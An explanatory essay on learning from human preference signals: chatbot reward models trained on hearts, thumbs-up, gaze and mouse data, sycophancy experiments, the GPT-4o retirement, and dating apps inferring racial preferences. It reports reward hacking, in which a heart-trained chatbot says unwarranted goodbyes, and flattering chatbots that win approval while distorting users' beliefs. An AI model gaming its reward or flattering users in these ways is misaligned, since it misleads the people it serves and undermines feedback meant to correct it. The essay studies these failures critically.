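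The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts predicted return visits. New users whose share of hearted answers on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often.

Users hearted only about one message in 1,000. Han and colleagues collected a million examples, a tenth of them hearted messages, and trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a message would get a heart. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the hearted one higher 85% of the time. Its average score for a version of the assistant also predicted the change in the share of messages that users hearted in live tests, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten past versions.

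They then trained three chatbots using this reward model, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one that scored highest. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight for hearts varied. In the live test, each chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

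| Measure | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger gain in hearts is clear, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The smaller gain is only just distinguishable from chance, with a range of 0.7% to 18.7%. Both gains are also small in absolute terms, as the most strongly optimised chatbot received 280 extra hearts per million messages. The test can't show what the people who gave no hearts thought of it.

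Han and colleagues describe the drop in helpfulness as 4% for one chatbot and 16% for the other, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a more useful measure, converting a gap of 0.25 points into a prediction by the helpfulness model that annotators would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time. This is a modest but real loss.

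### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

People often give a heart as they leave a chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot then raised its score by saying goodbye when nobody was leaving. One user returned to an earlier conversation with a greeting, and the chatbot replied that it had been nice chatting. When another user typed gibberish, the most strongly optimised version said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original chatbot.

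The farewells account for little of the increase in hearts. Even if each additional message containing "bye" were twice as likely as usual to get a heart, the rise in such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would have increased hearts by only about 2%. Han and colleagues attribute most of the gain to a more cheerful tone. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The length of the answers hardly changed. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the researchers considered it useful mainly for style.

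They regard the goodbyes as reward hacking and suggest counting hearts only for answers that already score well on helpfulness. A goodbye could then earn the reward at the end of a chat but not in reply to a greeting.

### Approval of flattery and accidental approval

Both companies trained on easily collected signs of approval, but their chatbots went wrong in different ways. HH did too much to keep people talking, while Meta's chatbot tried to end conversations. If OpenAI's explanation is right, its users did approve of flattering answers when they rated them, and many people objected once they saw how the model behaved in general. Meta's users gave hearts at the end of pleasant chats, and the reward model associated those hearts with the goodbyes, which the users had never approved of.

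The problems need different remedies. Meta could show people two versions of the same mid-conversation message, one with a farewell and one without, and train on their choices. Hardly anyone would choose the misplaced farewell, so the bonus for "bye" would disappear. The same method could make a flattering chatbot worse, because people might choose the flattering version every time. Correcting that would require evidence of what people think of the flattery later, or once they know how the chatbot treats everyone else.

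A chatbot's compliment is informative only if the chatbot sometimes withholds it. A person who rates one answer can't tell whether "this is a brilliant idea" is a considered opinion or the reply to every idea. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions by ChatGPT users. Some users said ChatGPT's feedback had become meaningless because it praised any position. Others lost motivation when they realised that their confidence rested on flattery. About 9% of the discussions contained serious concerns, but some users valued the same behaviour as emotional support.

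The public reaction to HH is imperfect evidence that people changed their minds. The complaints came from the most vocal users, who may not have been the ones who gave the thumbs-up. People may also have approved of useful answers that happened to be flattering. To find out whether flattery itself wins approval, researchers have to vary it while keeping the answers otherwise as similar as possible.

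### Do people rate flattering answers higher?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half got a chatbot that took their side, and half got one that disapproved of what they had done.

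People rated the supportive chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. After the chat, they felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict, and the effects were in the same direction. Telling some of them that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had made no detectable difference to its influence.

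This is good evidence that approval earns higher ratings than disapproval, but the experiments had no neutral chatbot. The researchers had tried neutral answers and found that people often took them as support. It is also unclear who judged the real conflicts correctly. In the imagined cases, a large online community had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the real ones, the critical chatbot disapproved because it was instructed to, so some people who felt less in the right after talking to it may have been blameless.

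*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) measured how people rated replies, ranging from critical to extremely flattering, to personal and work conflicts. Ratings were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and lower for critical or flattering ones. In most conditions, participants didn't find the flattering replies any warmer. But they were judging prepared replies, and flattery is probably easier to spot when it is aimed at someone else.

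The two results are consistent if people like support only up to a point. A reward model could still learn to reward excessive praise if nearly all the answers in its training data range from critical to mildly supportive. Within that range, more support always means higher ratings, so a model that extends the trend will give its highest scores to excessively supportive answers, which people would dislike. OpenAI has not reported whether this happened with HH.

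Users may also respond less favorably to a candid chatbot. Naveed and Fain found that people trusted the accuracy-first version of their chatbot less than the ordinary one. People who used the accuracy-first version were also more likely to end a discussion less confident in their opinion, although the overall test of confidence was inconclusive. Losing some confidence can be good if the opinion was weakly supported, but users are unlikely to give a thumbs-up for it.

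Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used an AI classifier to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they showed signs of having adopted a false belief with the chatbot's encouragement.

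Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's decisions in ways that went against their values. Some regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". This result is partly circular, because the classifier used expressions of regret to find these cases. It still suggests that ratings given before the consequences are known, as most are, can differ from ratings given afterwards.

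A bias in thumbs data need not reach the finished chatbot. Sharma and colleagues used a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose among 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts. Its choices neither increased nor reduced the share of answers that encouraged people to give up their own judgement, although the raw thumbs data was biased towards such answers.

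### What people say when they know

Cheng and colleagues noticed that participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If people valued its answers because they seemed impartial, they would lose that reason once they learned that it took everyone's side. Their high ratings would then depend on a mistake, which is the best argument so far for treating the preference as one they would not endorse.

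Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. All 2,610 participants talked to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A stronger version added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

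People who saw either warning trusted the chatbot less, found it less objective and were less keen to return, so their preference weakened when they knew about the flattery. The effects were small, with the simpler warning lowering willingness to return by 0.15 standard deviations. If these ratings follow a bell curve, a random person without the warning would be keener to return than a random person with it only about 54% of the time. Neither warning changed how understood and cared for people felt, and only the stronger one clearly lowered their rating of the quality of the chatbot's answers.

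The warnings didn't reliably make people less sure they were right or more willing to make amends, though a small effect on how sure they were is still possible. So people who distrust a chatbot may still be influenced by it, and a low trust rating doesn't prove they resisted the flattery.

A general warning also differs from seeing the effect on oneself. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people tend to accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. After the experiment, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had been instructed to side with them, but they report no later ratings. Asking for ratings again at that point would have been a simple test of whether people stood by their first answers. The researchers could also have shown participants a neutral chatbot's response to the same conflict and asked which chatbot they wanted to use next time.

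### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. When the company announced it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, users protested again, and some tried to build copies of it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

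These protests deserve more weight than a thumbs-up because the campaigners had used GPT-4o for months, knew about the criticism of it and gave reasons for wanting to keep it. The #keep4o campaign said in its press statement that people relied on the model for professional, creative and clinical stability. Their preference comes close to an endorsed one, which counts against any claim that all users would reject what the model had learned from them.

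But the campaign was not defending HH, which had lasted only a few days. It also rejected the description of GPT-4o as "excessively flattering". Someone who values a model's warmth and denies that it flatters has endorsed only the warmth. They might change their opinion if they saw the model praise bad ideas. Attachment may also have influenced their reasons, though that is true of many things people value on reflection.

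OpenAI said that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day before its retirement, perhaps 100,000 people. This figure probably understates the demand, because free users couldn't choose the model and many people stay with the default. It also doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have kept the model, because a company can have good reason to withdraw a product that some users sincerely want. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died, though the cases don't show how often flattery was the cause.

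OpenAI now lets users choose a style such as "friendly" or "candid" and adjust the chatbot's warmth, which avoids imposing one personality on everyone. A setting chosen in advance is better evidence of what someone wants than their reaction to a compliment, much like the limits people set on their own social media use. Offering this choice works only if a friendly chatbot can still tell people they are wrong.

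### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI first explained the April update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for". It added that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked.

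This avoids the main weakness of watch time, but OpenAI says in the same statement that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. According to OpenAI employees, HH had done well on daily returns. People may come back because the last answer solved their problem, because it didn't, or because they enjoy the praise. Measuring long-term use doesn't distinguish these reasons either, since a person can depend on a chatbot for years.

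In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That goal gives the company a reason to prefer a flattering chatbot if flattery brings people back. Whether people did what they came to do would be a better measure, but OpenAI didn't explain in its statement how it tracks this.

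## Reward models trained on gaze and mouse movement

Meta's users gave a heart to only about one message in 1,000, but everyone who reads a chatbot's answer moves their eyes, and most people at a computer also move the mouse. Several research teams have tried to use these movements to improve reward models. Twitter's photo cropper learned from the same kind of signal. Some teams use a computer to predict how people would read an answer, while others record real readers.

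### Predicted eye movements

*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced GazeReward. An ordinary reward model converts each token of a question and answer into a list of numbers, then computes a score from these lists. GazeReward also uses numbers that describe how a reader would look at each token, such as how long their eyes would rest on it. A small network converts these gaze numbers into the same format as the text's lists, and the system either places them before those lists or adds them to the lists. Training uses the usual Bradley–Terry formula.

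The researchers used two existing models to predict eye movements from text, rather than tracking anyone's eyes. These models had been trained on recordings of people reading ordinary English. The table shows how often the reward model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred.

| Starting model | Dataset | Text only | With predicted gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | OpenAssistant | 65.5% | 71.5% |
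| Llama 3 8B Instruct | OpenAssistant | 65.9% | 70.2% |
| Mistral 7B | OpenAssistant | 66.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | HelpSteer2 | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | HelpSteer2 | 54.1% | 58.7% |

The last column shows the best of three to six variants, all scored on the same few hundred test pairs, so it somewhat overstates the gain. But every variant beat the text-only model. The paper's claim of gains "over 10%" refers to relative improvement. The largest gain, from 53.3% to 62.4%, is 9 percentage points, or 17% of the starting figure.

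Predicted gaze can't show how a particular person reacted to an answer. The predictor works only from the text, so it would predict the same gaze for a delighted reader and a bored one. Its predictions may still help a reward model, because the predictor learned from real readers which words slow people down. The reward model might not learn this from the roughly 6,000 comparisons in each dataset.

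The extra input may also have helped for reasons unrelated to reading. Giving each answer the gaze data of a different answer is one way to check this. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) reports a similar test on models that answer questions about images. Accuracy was 55.9% with the right gaze data and 55.8% with shuffled data. GazeReward has a different task but needs the same check.

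People take in some of the text around the word they are looking at, mostly to its right. A later paper, *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), therefore spreads each token's predicted reading time over its neighbours and lets training decide how far. On the OpenAssistant data, this gave an accuracy of 74.8%, up from 69.2% for a model that already used predicted gaze. Spreading the time equally to both sides, which is less like human reading, gave 74.2%, so most of the gain may come from smoothing a noisy input.

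Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not use their reward model to train a chatbot, but Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025) trained one using predicted gaze in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*. Training with predicted gaze finished sooner than without it, and the results were as good or slightly better.

### What longer reading means

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a laboratory eye tracker to record 24 people reading chatbot answers for *OASST-ETC Dataset*. The participants read pairs of answers to 360 prompts, one answer at a time, and chose between them. They spent slightly longer per word (about 0.2 standard deviations) on answers labeled as rejected in the original dataset, which were not necessarily the ones they rejected themselves.

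The researchers also ran one of GazeReward's two predictors on the same answers. The pattern was weaker in its predictions, and the predicted difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only the answers on which their participants had agreed.

A second study, described below, found that people tend to spend *more* time on answers they like. The two results are compatible because one concerns time per word and the other total time. Suppose someone reads a good 100-word answer in 40 seconds and a poor 60-word answer in 30. The good answer takes more total time, but the poor one takes more time per word (0.5 seconds against 0.4). Preferred answers in the laboratory study were longer. So reading time, like watch time, can rise or fall with preference depending on how the researcher adjusts for length.

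### Recording the mouse and the eyes

For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded gaze and mouse movement outside the laboratory. Their dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 interactions between chatbots and 59 crowd workers, who used their own computers and webcams. Each worker picked a topic from Wikipedia, asked at least three questions about it and judged the answers. In 695 cases, they compared two answers shown side by side. About ten times a second, the website recorded the position of the mouse and an estimate of where the worker was looking.

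The researchers summarised each recording as a set of features, including how far into each answer the worker had read, how long they had spent on it, and where in the text they were at each stage. They used almost the same features for mouse movements as for eye movements. They then trained a random forest, the method Agan and colleagues used to rank films, to predict the worker's vote. One of its decision trees might first test whether the worker spent longer on the left answer, then whether they reached the end of the right one.

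The researchers trained each model on four-fifths of the comparisons and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every comparison.

| Model | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Language model, text only | 55.5% |
| Random forest, all features | 60.7% |
| Random forest, 50 best features | 64.2% |
| The same without gaze | 62.7% |
| The same without mouse | 60.9% |

The text-only score is close to chance because both answers came from capable chatbots and rarely had obvious faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the better answer only 53% of the time.

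Chang and colleagues report a rise in accuracy from 55% to 64%, but they chose the 50 best features using all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. Some of those features may have looked useful only by chance. The forest with all features avoids this problem, and it correctly predicted about 36 more of the 695 votes than the text-only model did, compared with about 60 more when using the 50 selected features. The movements seem to contain information about people's choices, but the real gain is probably closer to 5 percentage points than to 9.

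Some of that information may also come from voting itself. The researchers tried to exclude voting and typing time from some features, but other features cover the whole recording. If workers tended to move the mouse across their preferred answer on the way to the voting buttons, the forest could have learned from that movement instead of from how they read.

### From predicted votes to trained chatbots

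Chang and colleagues then used the predictions to train eight small language models with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely, without a separate scoring step. Another AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, gave marks out of 10 to each model's answers to 300 questions, before and after this training.

| Source of the preferences | Average gain in marks |
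|---|---|
| Workers' own votes | 0.11 |
| Text-only model | 0.12 |
| Forest with gaze and mouse | 0.19 |
| Forest with mouse, no gaze | 0.35 |
| Forest with gaze, no mouse | 0.11 |

The paper's summary reports that accuracy rose to 64% and the training gain rose from 0.12 to 0.35, but these results come from different forests. The most accurate forest used both gaze and mouse data, and its training gain was 0.19, which is not clearly better than the text-only model's. The gain of 0.35 came from the forest without gaze data. Chang and colleagues suspect that noise in the webcam data harmed the training.

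It is also odd that predicted votes produced a larger gain than the votes themselves. The forest without gaze disagreed with the workers more than a third of the time, so its predictions can't be a better record of what they chose. The researchers point out that a forest produces a confidence level with each prediction, which let them give more weight to clear cases. But the text-only model and the gaze-only forest also produce confidence levels, and their predictions did no better than the votes. Perhaps the mouse data helped filter out careless votes, or perhaps the resulting answers happened to suit GPT-4.1-mini.

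A small human evaluation offers some support. Crowd workers compared one model's answers to 30 prompts before and after training, and had to look up a claim from each answer online. They scored the model 0.38 higher after training on gaze and mouse data. The model trained on text-only predictions scored lower than before, though the paper gives the drop as 0.41 in one place and 0.05 in another. The workers took more care than someone casting a quick vote, but they were not the people whose movements had trained the model. They also didn't test the forest behind the gain of 0.35.

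After training with that forest, the models wrote answers about 11% shorter than before, even though voters liked long answers.

### Layout and scrolling

Gaze data can be biased, although Lopez-Cardona and colleagues wrote in the GazeReward paper that eye tracking, unlike questionnaires or annotation, "does not suffer from human biases". In the IFLLM recordings, people looked mostly at the early part of an answer, so a mistake near the end might leave little trace in the gaze data. Their attention centred on the opening words in the right-hand box, but shifted towards the end of the first line and the start of the next few in the left-hand box. They also read the left-hand answer faster.

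The length of an answer also changed the signal. People reached the end of short answers quickly and then reread them, but they moved through long ones more slowly. This could also explain part of the laboratory result, because the rejected answers there were shorter and rereading adds time per word.

The mouse pointer followed the worker's eyes closely only when an answer was too long for its box, because the worker then had to put the pointer over the text to scroll. With a short answer, the pointer could sit anywhere. If a worker enjoys two answers equally but only one needs scrolling, the mouse record will show more activity on that one. A larger box or smaller type could remove this difference, and a worker reading on a phone would produce no mouse data.

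A model can correct for some of this. The forest has separate features for the left and right boxes and for the length of each answer, so it can learn, for example, that extra time on the right is normal. Similarly, Joachims and colleagues could interpret clicks on search results because their log recorded the position of every link. But neither a mouse path nor a gaze recording directly shows whether someone lingered out of interest or confusion.

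### Immediate choices and considered ones

Fairly good evidence shows that gaze helps predict a person's immediate choice, and some of the best comes from studies of pictures. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people as they made 1,800 choices between two AI-generated images. Where a person looked last predicted the choice 76% of the time. Without that information, other features such as viewing time still predicted 68% of choices in tests on people whose data had not been used for training.

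Much of the signal in people's gaze appears only as they decide. People looked at both images about equally until roughly a second before they pressed the key, then shifted their gaze towards the one they chose. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore think it may be premature to train reward models on gaze alone, since asking for the choice is hardly slower. They also cite earlier experiments in which steering people's gaze influenced what they chose. If someone picks an image because a bright colour held their gaze, the gaze data will match the choice but won't show whether they would endorse it on reflection.

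Gaze may be more useful for finding uncertain votes. People who felt unsure switched their gaze between the images more often. Predictions of whether a choice was confident or uncertain, based on the number of switches, were right 66% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing "uncertain". Giving uncertain votes less weight might bring a reward model closer to what people endorse, though people can also be confident in biased choices.

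None of these studies tested whether gaze or mouse data helps predict *endorsed* preferences, and none looked for status bias or a preference for attractive people. Some images in the last experiment showed people, but the researchers did not analyse which parts of an image participants looked at.

Predicting quick votes more accurately doesn't show that a model has learned preferences people would endorse. Suppose people make 1,000 quick choices and reverse 200 of them after careful thought. A text-only model predicts 55% of the quick choices and a model with gaze data predicts 64%, and each is equally accurate whether or not the person later changes their mind. The table shows how often each model's predictions would match the considered choices.

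| Choices | Text only | With gaze |
|---|---|---|
| 800 that people kept | 55% | 64% |
| 200 that people reversed | 45% | 36% |
| All 1,000 | 53% | 58% |

The model with gaze data looks better overall, but it has learned nothing about people's second thoughts and does worse on the choices they reversed. A proper test would report those choices separately.

### A test that would settle it

Researchers could record people's eye and mouse movements while they choose quickly between answers, each shown with an author's name and photograph. They would assign impressive job titles and attractive portraits at random, so that neither was related to quality. A week later, the same people would judge the answers again with plenty of time, the facts checked and the authors hidden. The researchers would then show each person how the titles and portraits had affected their first choices and ask whether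 they accepted that influence.

Some people would change their answers by chance, so a second group should repeat the quick task without new information to measure how often this happens. The researchers would also need far more data than IFLLM has. If people reversed a fifth of its 695 comparisons, there would be only 139 reversals, too few to detect a small improvement.

Researchers could then train three reward models on the first choices, using text alone, text with the recorded movements, and text with movements shuffled between comparisons. If the real movements helped predict the considered judgements, including the reversed ones, and the shuffled movements did not, that would support the second claim. If the model with real movements gave more weight to titles and good looks that people had rejected, the movements would have made the bias worse.

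### Signals people can't withhold

Researchers have begun to use brain activity in a similar way. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded ten people's brain activity with scalp electrodes while they viewed generated images. A classifier trained on these recordings was about 81% accurate at detecting whether a person was satisfied. When it detected dissatisfaction, the system rewrote the prompt and generated a new image. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this raised the share of satisfactory images from 65% to 92%. But the 65% was for first images only, and several more attempts would probably have raised it even without the brain signal.

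Participants rated each image twice in quick succession, and the researchers discarded the cases where the ratings differed. This made the signal easier to learn, but it also removed cases in which people had changed their minds.

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes the brain's response to a robot's mistakes as "automatically and involuntarily generated", and treats this as an advantage because the person doesn't have to stop and give feedback. It also means the person can't choose which reactions to share. Such a signal could give more control to people who can't speak or type, whom Zhang and colleagues hope to help, but it could leave others with less.

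People have more control over a mouse than over their gaze, but few think of its path as feedback. Recording it doesn't require a camera, so users may not notice. The participants in IFLLM agreed to the recording, but Chang and colleagues warn that companies might track people without asking. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that hidden inferences from gaze could be used to manipulate people. Meaningful consent would have to cover the recording, what a company infers from the movements, and what it trains with them.

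## Dating apps and the dispute over which preference is a person's own

Dating apps ask people what they want in a partner and then record whom they like, so any gap between the two is easy to see. The best-known case involves Coffee Meets Bagel, which at the time sent each user one suggested match a day. In 2016, BuzzFeed News described an Arab woman who had told the app her ethnicity and chosen "no preference" for her matches' ethnicity. All the men the app sent her appeared to be Arab or Muslim, judging by their names and photos. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, lists a similar complaint published in LA Weekly in 2013.

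### What the app inferred

Customer service told the woman that because she had no preference, the app sent her men who strongly preferred women of her ethnicity. It also said the company's data showed that people who claim to have no preference still prefer their own ethnicity, "subconsciously or otherwise". Dawoon Kang, one of the app's founders, told BuzzFeed News that millions of matches supported this, but denied that the app was calling its users secretly racist. The app had too little information about a new user, so it relied on data about other people to maximise that user's "connection rate".

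So the app had not necessarily detected any racial preference in this woman's own behaviour. Suppose she likes 20% of men regardless of their background, while Arab men like her 40% of the time and other men 20%. The chance of a mutual like is then 8% with an Arab man and 4% with anyone else. An app that picks the most likely match each day will send her an Arab man every day, even though she treats everyone alike.

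Other men's preferences may also explain complaints that don't fit Kang's account. White women with no stated preference told BuzzFeed News that they saw mostly Asian men. At one point 29% of the app's users were Asian and 55% were white, and every white woman who had selected only one ethnicity had selected white. White women who selected "no preference" were therefore among the few the app could show to Asian men. Only some of the complaints fit the usual summary that the app matched people with their own race. The evidence is anecdotal, since it comes mainly from the reporter's friends and colleagues, and the article gives no figures for Kang's main claim.

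The app suggested only one man a day, so it could hardly have learned the woman's own preference. Suppose it had suggested 100 Arab men and 100 other men over 200 days, and she had liked 30 of the Arab men and 20 of the others. Someone with no preference would show a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

### Do people who say race doesn't matter choose by race?

Larger datasets give Kang some support. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014), the political scientists Neil Malhotra and Greg Huber and the computer scientist Ashton Anderson worked with Microsoft researchers on data from Yahoo Personals, a now-closed dating site. They compared the race people said they wanted with the profiles they clicked on. Their published paper reports that people tended to choose their own race even when they had claimed no preference. But those who had stated a same-race preference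 did so more strongly, so the stated preferences were informative too. *Who is Dating Whom* (2014) reports similar results from a large Chinese site, where users were more likely to reply to people who fitted their stated preferences, but their behaviour also differed significantly from those preferences.

Clicks on a real site depend on who is available and what their profiles contain. For *Not Just a Preference* (2022), Ma and Gajos built a simulated dating site to control for this. They used AI-generated faces that other people had rated about equally attractive, and wrote the profiles from each participant's own answers to questions such as whether they enjoyed camping. Each participant saw five Asian, five Black and five white profiles. Every Black profile had a white counterpart that fitted the participant's answers equally well. Afterwards, 1,338 of the 1,907 participants said race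 had not been an important factor in their decisions.

These participants still favoured white profiles slightly. With the usual swiping layout, they chose only the white profile in 25% of pairs and only the Black profile in 15%, and treated the two alike in 60%. The paper reports an average bias of 0.043 on a scale from −1 to 1, but those percentages give about 0.10, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The average was 0.09 for men and 0.00 for women.

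When the site showed a person's answers first and their name and photo last, the average bias fell from 0.043 to 0.012. Participants had the same information in both versions, so part of the bias came from the layout. Asking people to reconsider after seeing a compatibility score had no clear effect.

The experiment can't show whether people were avoiding Black profiles or favouring their own race. White participants outnumbered Black participants by almost three to one, and the analysis left out participants' race. If everyone mildly preferred their own race, the average would favour white profiles. More than half the participants had never used a dating site, and no participant could get a date through the experiment.

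### What apps learn about popularity and ethnicity

Apps also learn who is popular. *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms* (Celdir, Cho and Hwang, 2023) uses fifteen months of data on about 199,000 men and 40,000 women from a South Korean service that sent each user two suggestions a day. Users scored the people they saw from 1 to 5. A person whose average score was one point higher received 64% more recommendations, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, region and religion. The score reflects education and work as well as looks, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of looks.

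Favouring popular people can waste users' time. Women with above-average scores accepted 7.8% of the messages they received, compared with 13% for other women. At those rates, showing a man the more popular of two women creates more matches only if he is at least 1.7 times as likely to write to her. But a platform that earns money from each message he sends would earn more by showing him the popular woman even if he is only slightly more likely to write to her.

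In the researchers' simulations, maximising revenue disadvantaged less popular women more than maximising matches did. For less popular men, the two goals produced about the same bias. When the app showed every user equally often, there were far fewer matches, unless users were already receiving more messages than they could handle. Some popularity bias may therefore help users find partners, but users can't easily judge whether they accept this bias if they don't know about it. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the researchers want platforms to be more open about how their algorithms work.

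*Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2024) reports that when the Dutch app Breeze surveyed its users, they said their suggestions lacked ethnic diversity. Breeze's algorithm learned from likes and profile texts, without access to photos or ethnicity, and favoured pairs who were likely to like each other. Most users were white, so if they tended to prefer white partners, the algorithm would show non-white users less often.

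Breeze took this suspicion to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which issues advisory opinions on discrimination. In September 2023 the institute found indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral practice disadvantaged an ethnic group, and told Breeze to prevent such discrimination. But it accepted Breeze's assumptions about its users and its algorithm without measuring how often the app showed each group. The case is good evidence that some users wanted more diversity than they got, but not of how large the bias was.

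### Choice as evidence

A user who selects "no preference" and then mostly likes people of one race raises an old problem in economics and philosophy. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on people's purchases, without claims about what goes on in their minds. His main requirement was consistency. Someone who buys A when they could afford B should not buy B at another time when they could afford A. If a person's choices are consistent enough, an economist can describe them as following a ranking.

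This approach is appealing for dating because choosing a person has consequences that ticking a box mostly lacks. A like on Breeze is a serious commitment because the app has no chat function, charges users for each match and restricts them from backing out of dates. But choices reveal preferences only among the options a person had. The Arab woman's likes could not show whether she would have turned down the men the app never showed her. If she had liked several of the Arab men, the app could have counted those likes as evidence of a preference that its own selection had produced.

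The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that people choose for many reasons besides what they would enjoy most. For example, someone may keep a promise they would rather break. A dating app records the same swipe whether a person passes over a profile because they feel no attraction, expect to be rejected, or fear their parents' disapproval. Ma and Gajos note that some Black people look for Black partners to avoid racism from others, a reason the swipe also doesn't record.

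Sen thought economists had overestimated how hard it is to ask people about their motives and underestimated how hard it is to infer those motives from behaviour. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) quotes him as saying that observers need "other sources of information, including introspection and discussion". These sources help explain a choice, but they don't determine which of a person's motives should count.

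### Which desires are a person's own?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered an answer in 1971. People have desires about their desires, and Frankfurt was especially interested in which desire a person wants to act on. His example is a drug addict who craves the drug but wants to act on a different desire. When the addict gives in to the craving, they act against the desire that is more truly their own. A second addict may be happy with the craving, and a third may not care which desire they act on.

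Someone who mostly likes people of their own race may likewise wish that race did not affect them, be content with the pattern, or never have thought about it. On Frankfurt's account, the bias is not fully the person's own only in the first case. In the third case, the person has not yet formed a view of the attraction, so an app has only the attraction itself to respect.

A common objection is that pressure can shape what people want on reflection as much as it shapes their immediate desires. Suppose a gay man has grown up ashamed of being attracted to men and wants to act only on whatever attraction he can feel towards women. Under Frankfurt's test, this wish seems to count as his real will, and an app that followed it would show him women. Frankfurt later required people to be wholehearted about the desire they identify with, which excludes those who feel torn but not someone whose upbringing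 has left him without doubts.

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a different test, based on whether a preference depends on a mistake. He distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. This test would help a user who avoids a group because they wrongly believe its members would never reply. It might also help someone who believes they ignore race, since the app could show them data on their own choices.

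Attraction isn't a factual belief, so a user may learn everything relevant and still feel it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general problem. To correct a preference, someone must decide what counts as full information or a distorting condition, and the preferences themselves don't settle this. For example, an app could count seeing a photo first as a distortion because it increases racial bias, or count seeing it last as a distortion because people also want to know whether they're physically attracted to a date.

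Harsanyi also excluded malicious preferences, such as sadism and envy, when adding up what is good for society. That exclusion might apply to a user who rejects a group out of contempt, but not to one who simply feels more attraction to another group. An app can't use swipes to tell these users apart.

### Are stated views polite fictions?

Kang reasonably suspects that people misreport their racial preferences. Few people want to admit that race affects whom they find attractive, and some may not admit it to themselves. Ma and Gajos asked about race only after participants had made their choices, so some may have said it was unimportant because they were embarrassed.

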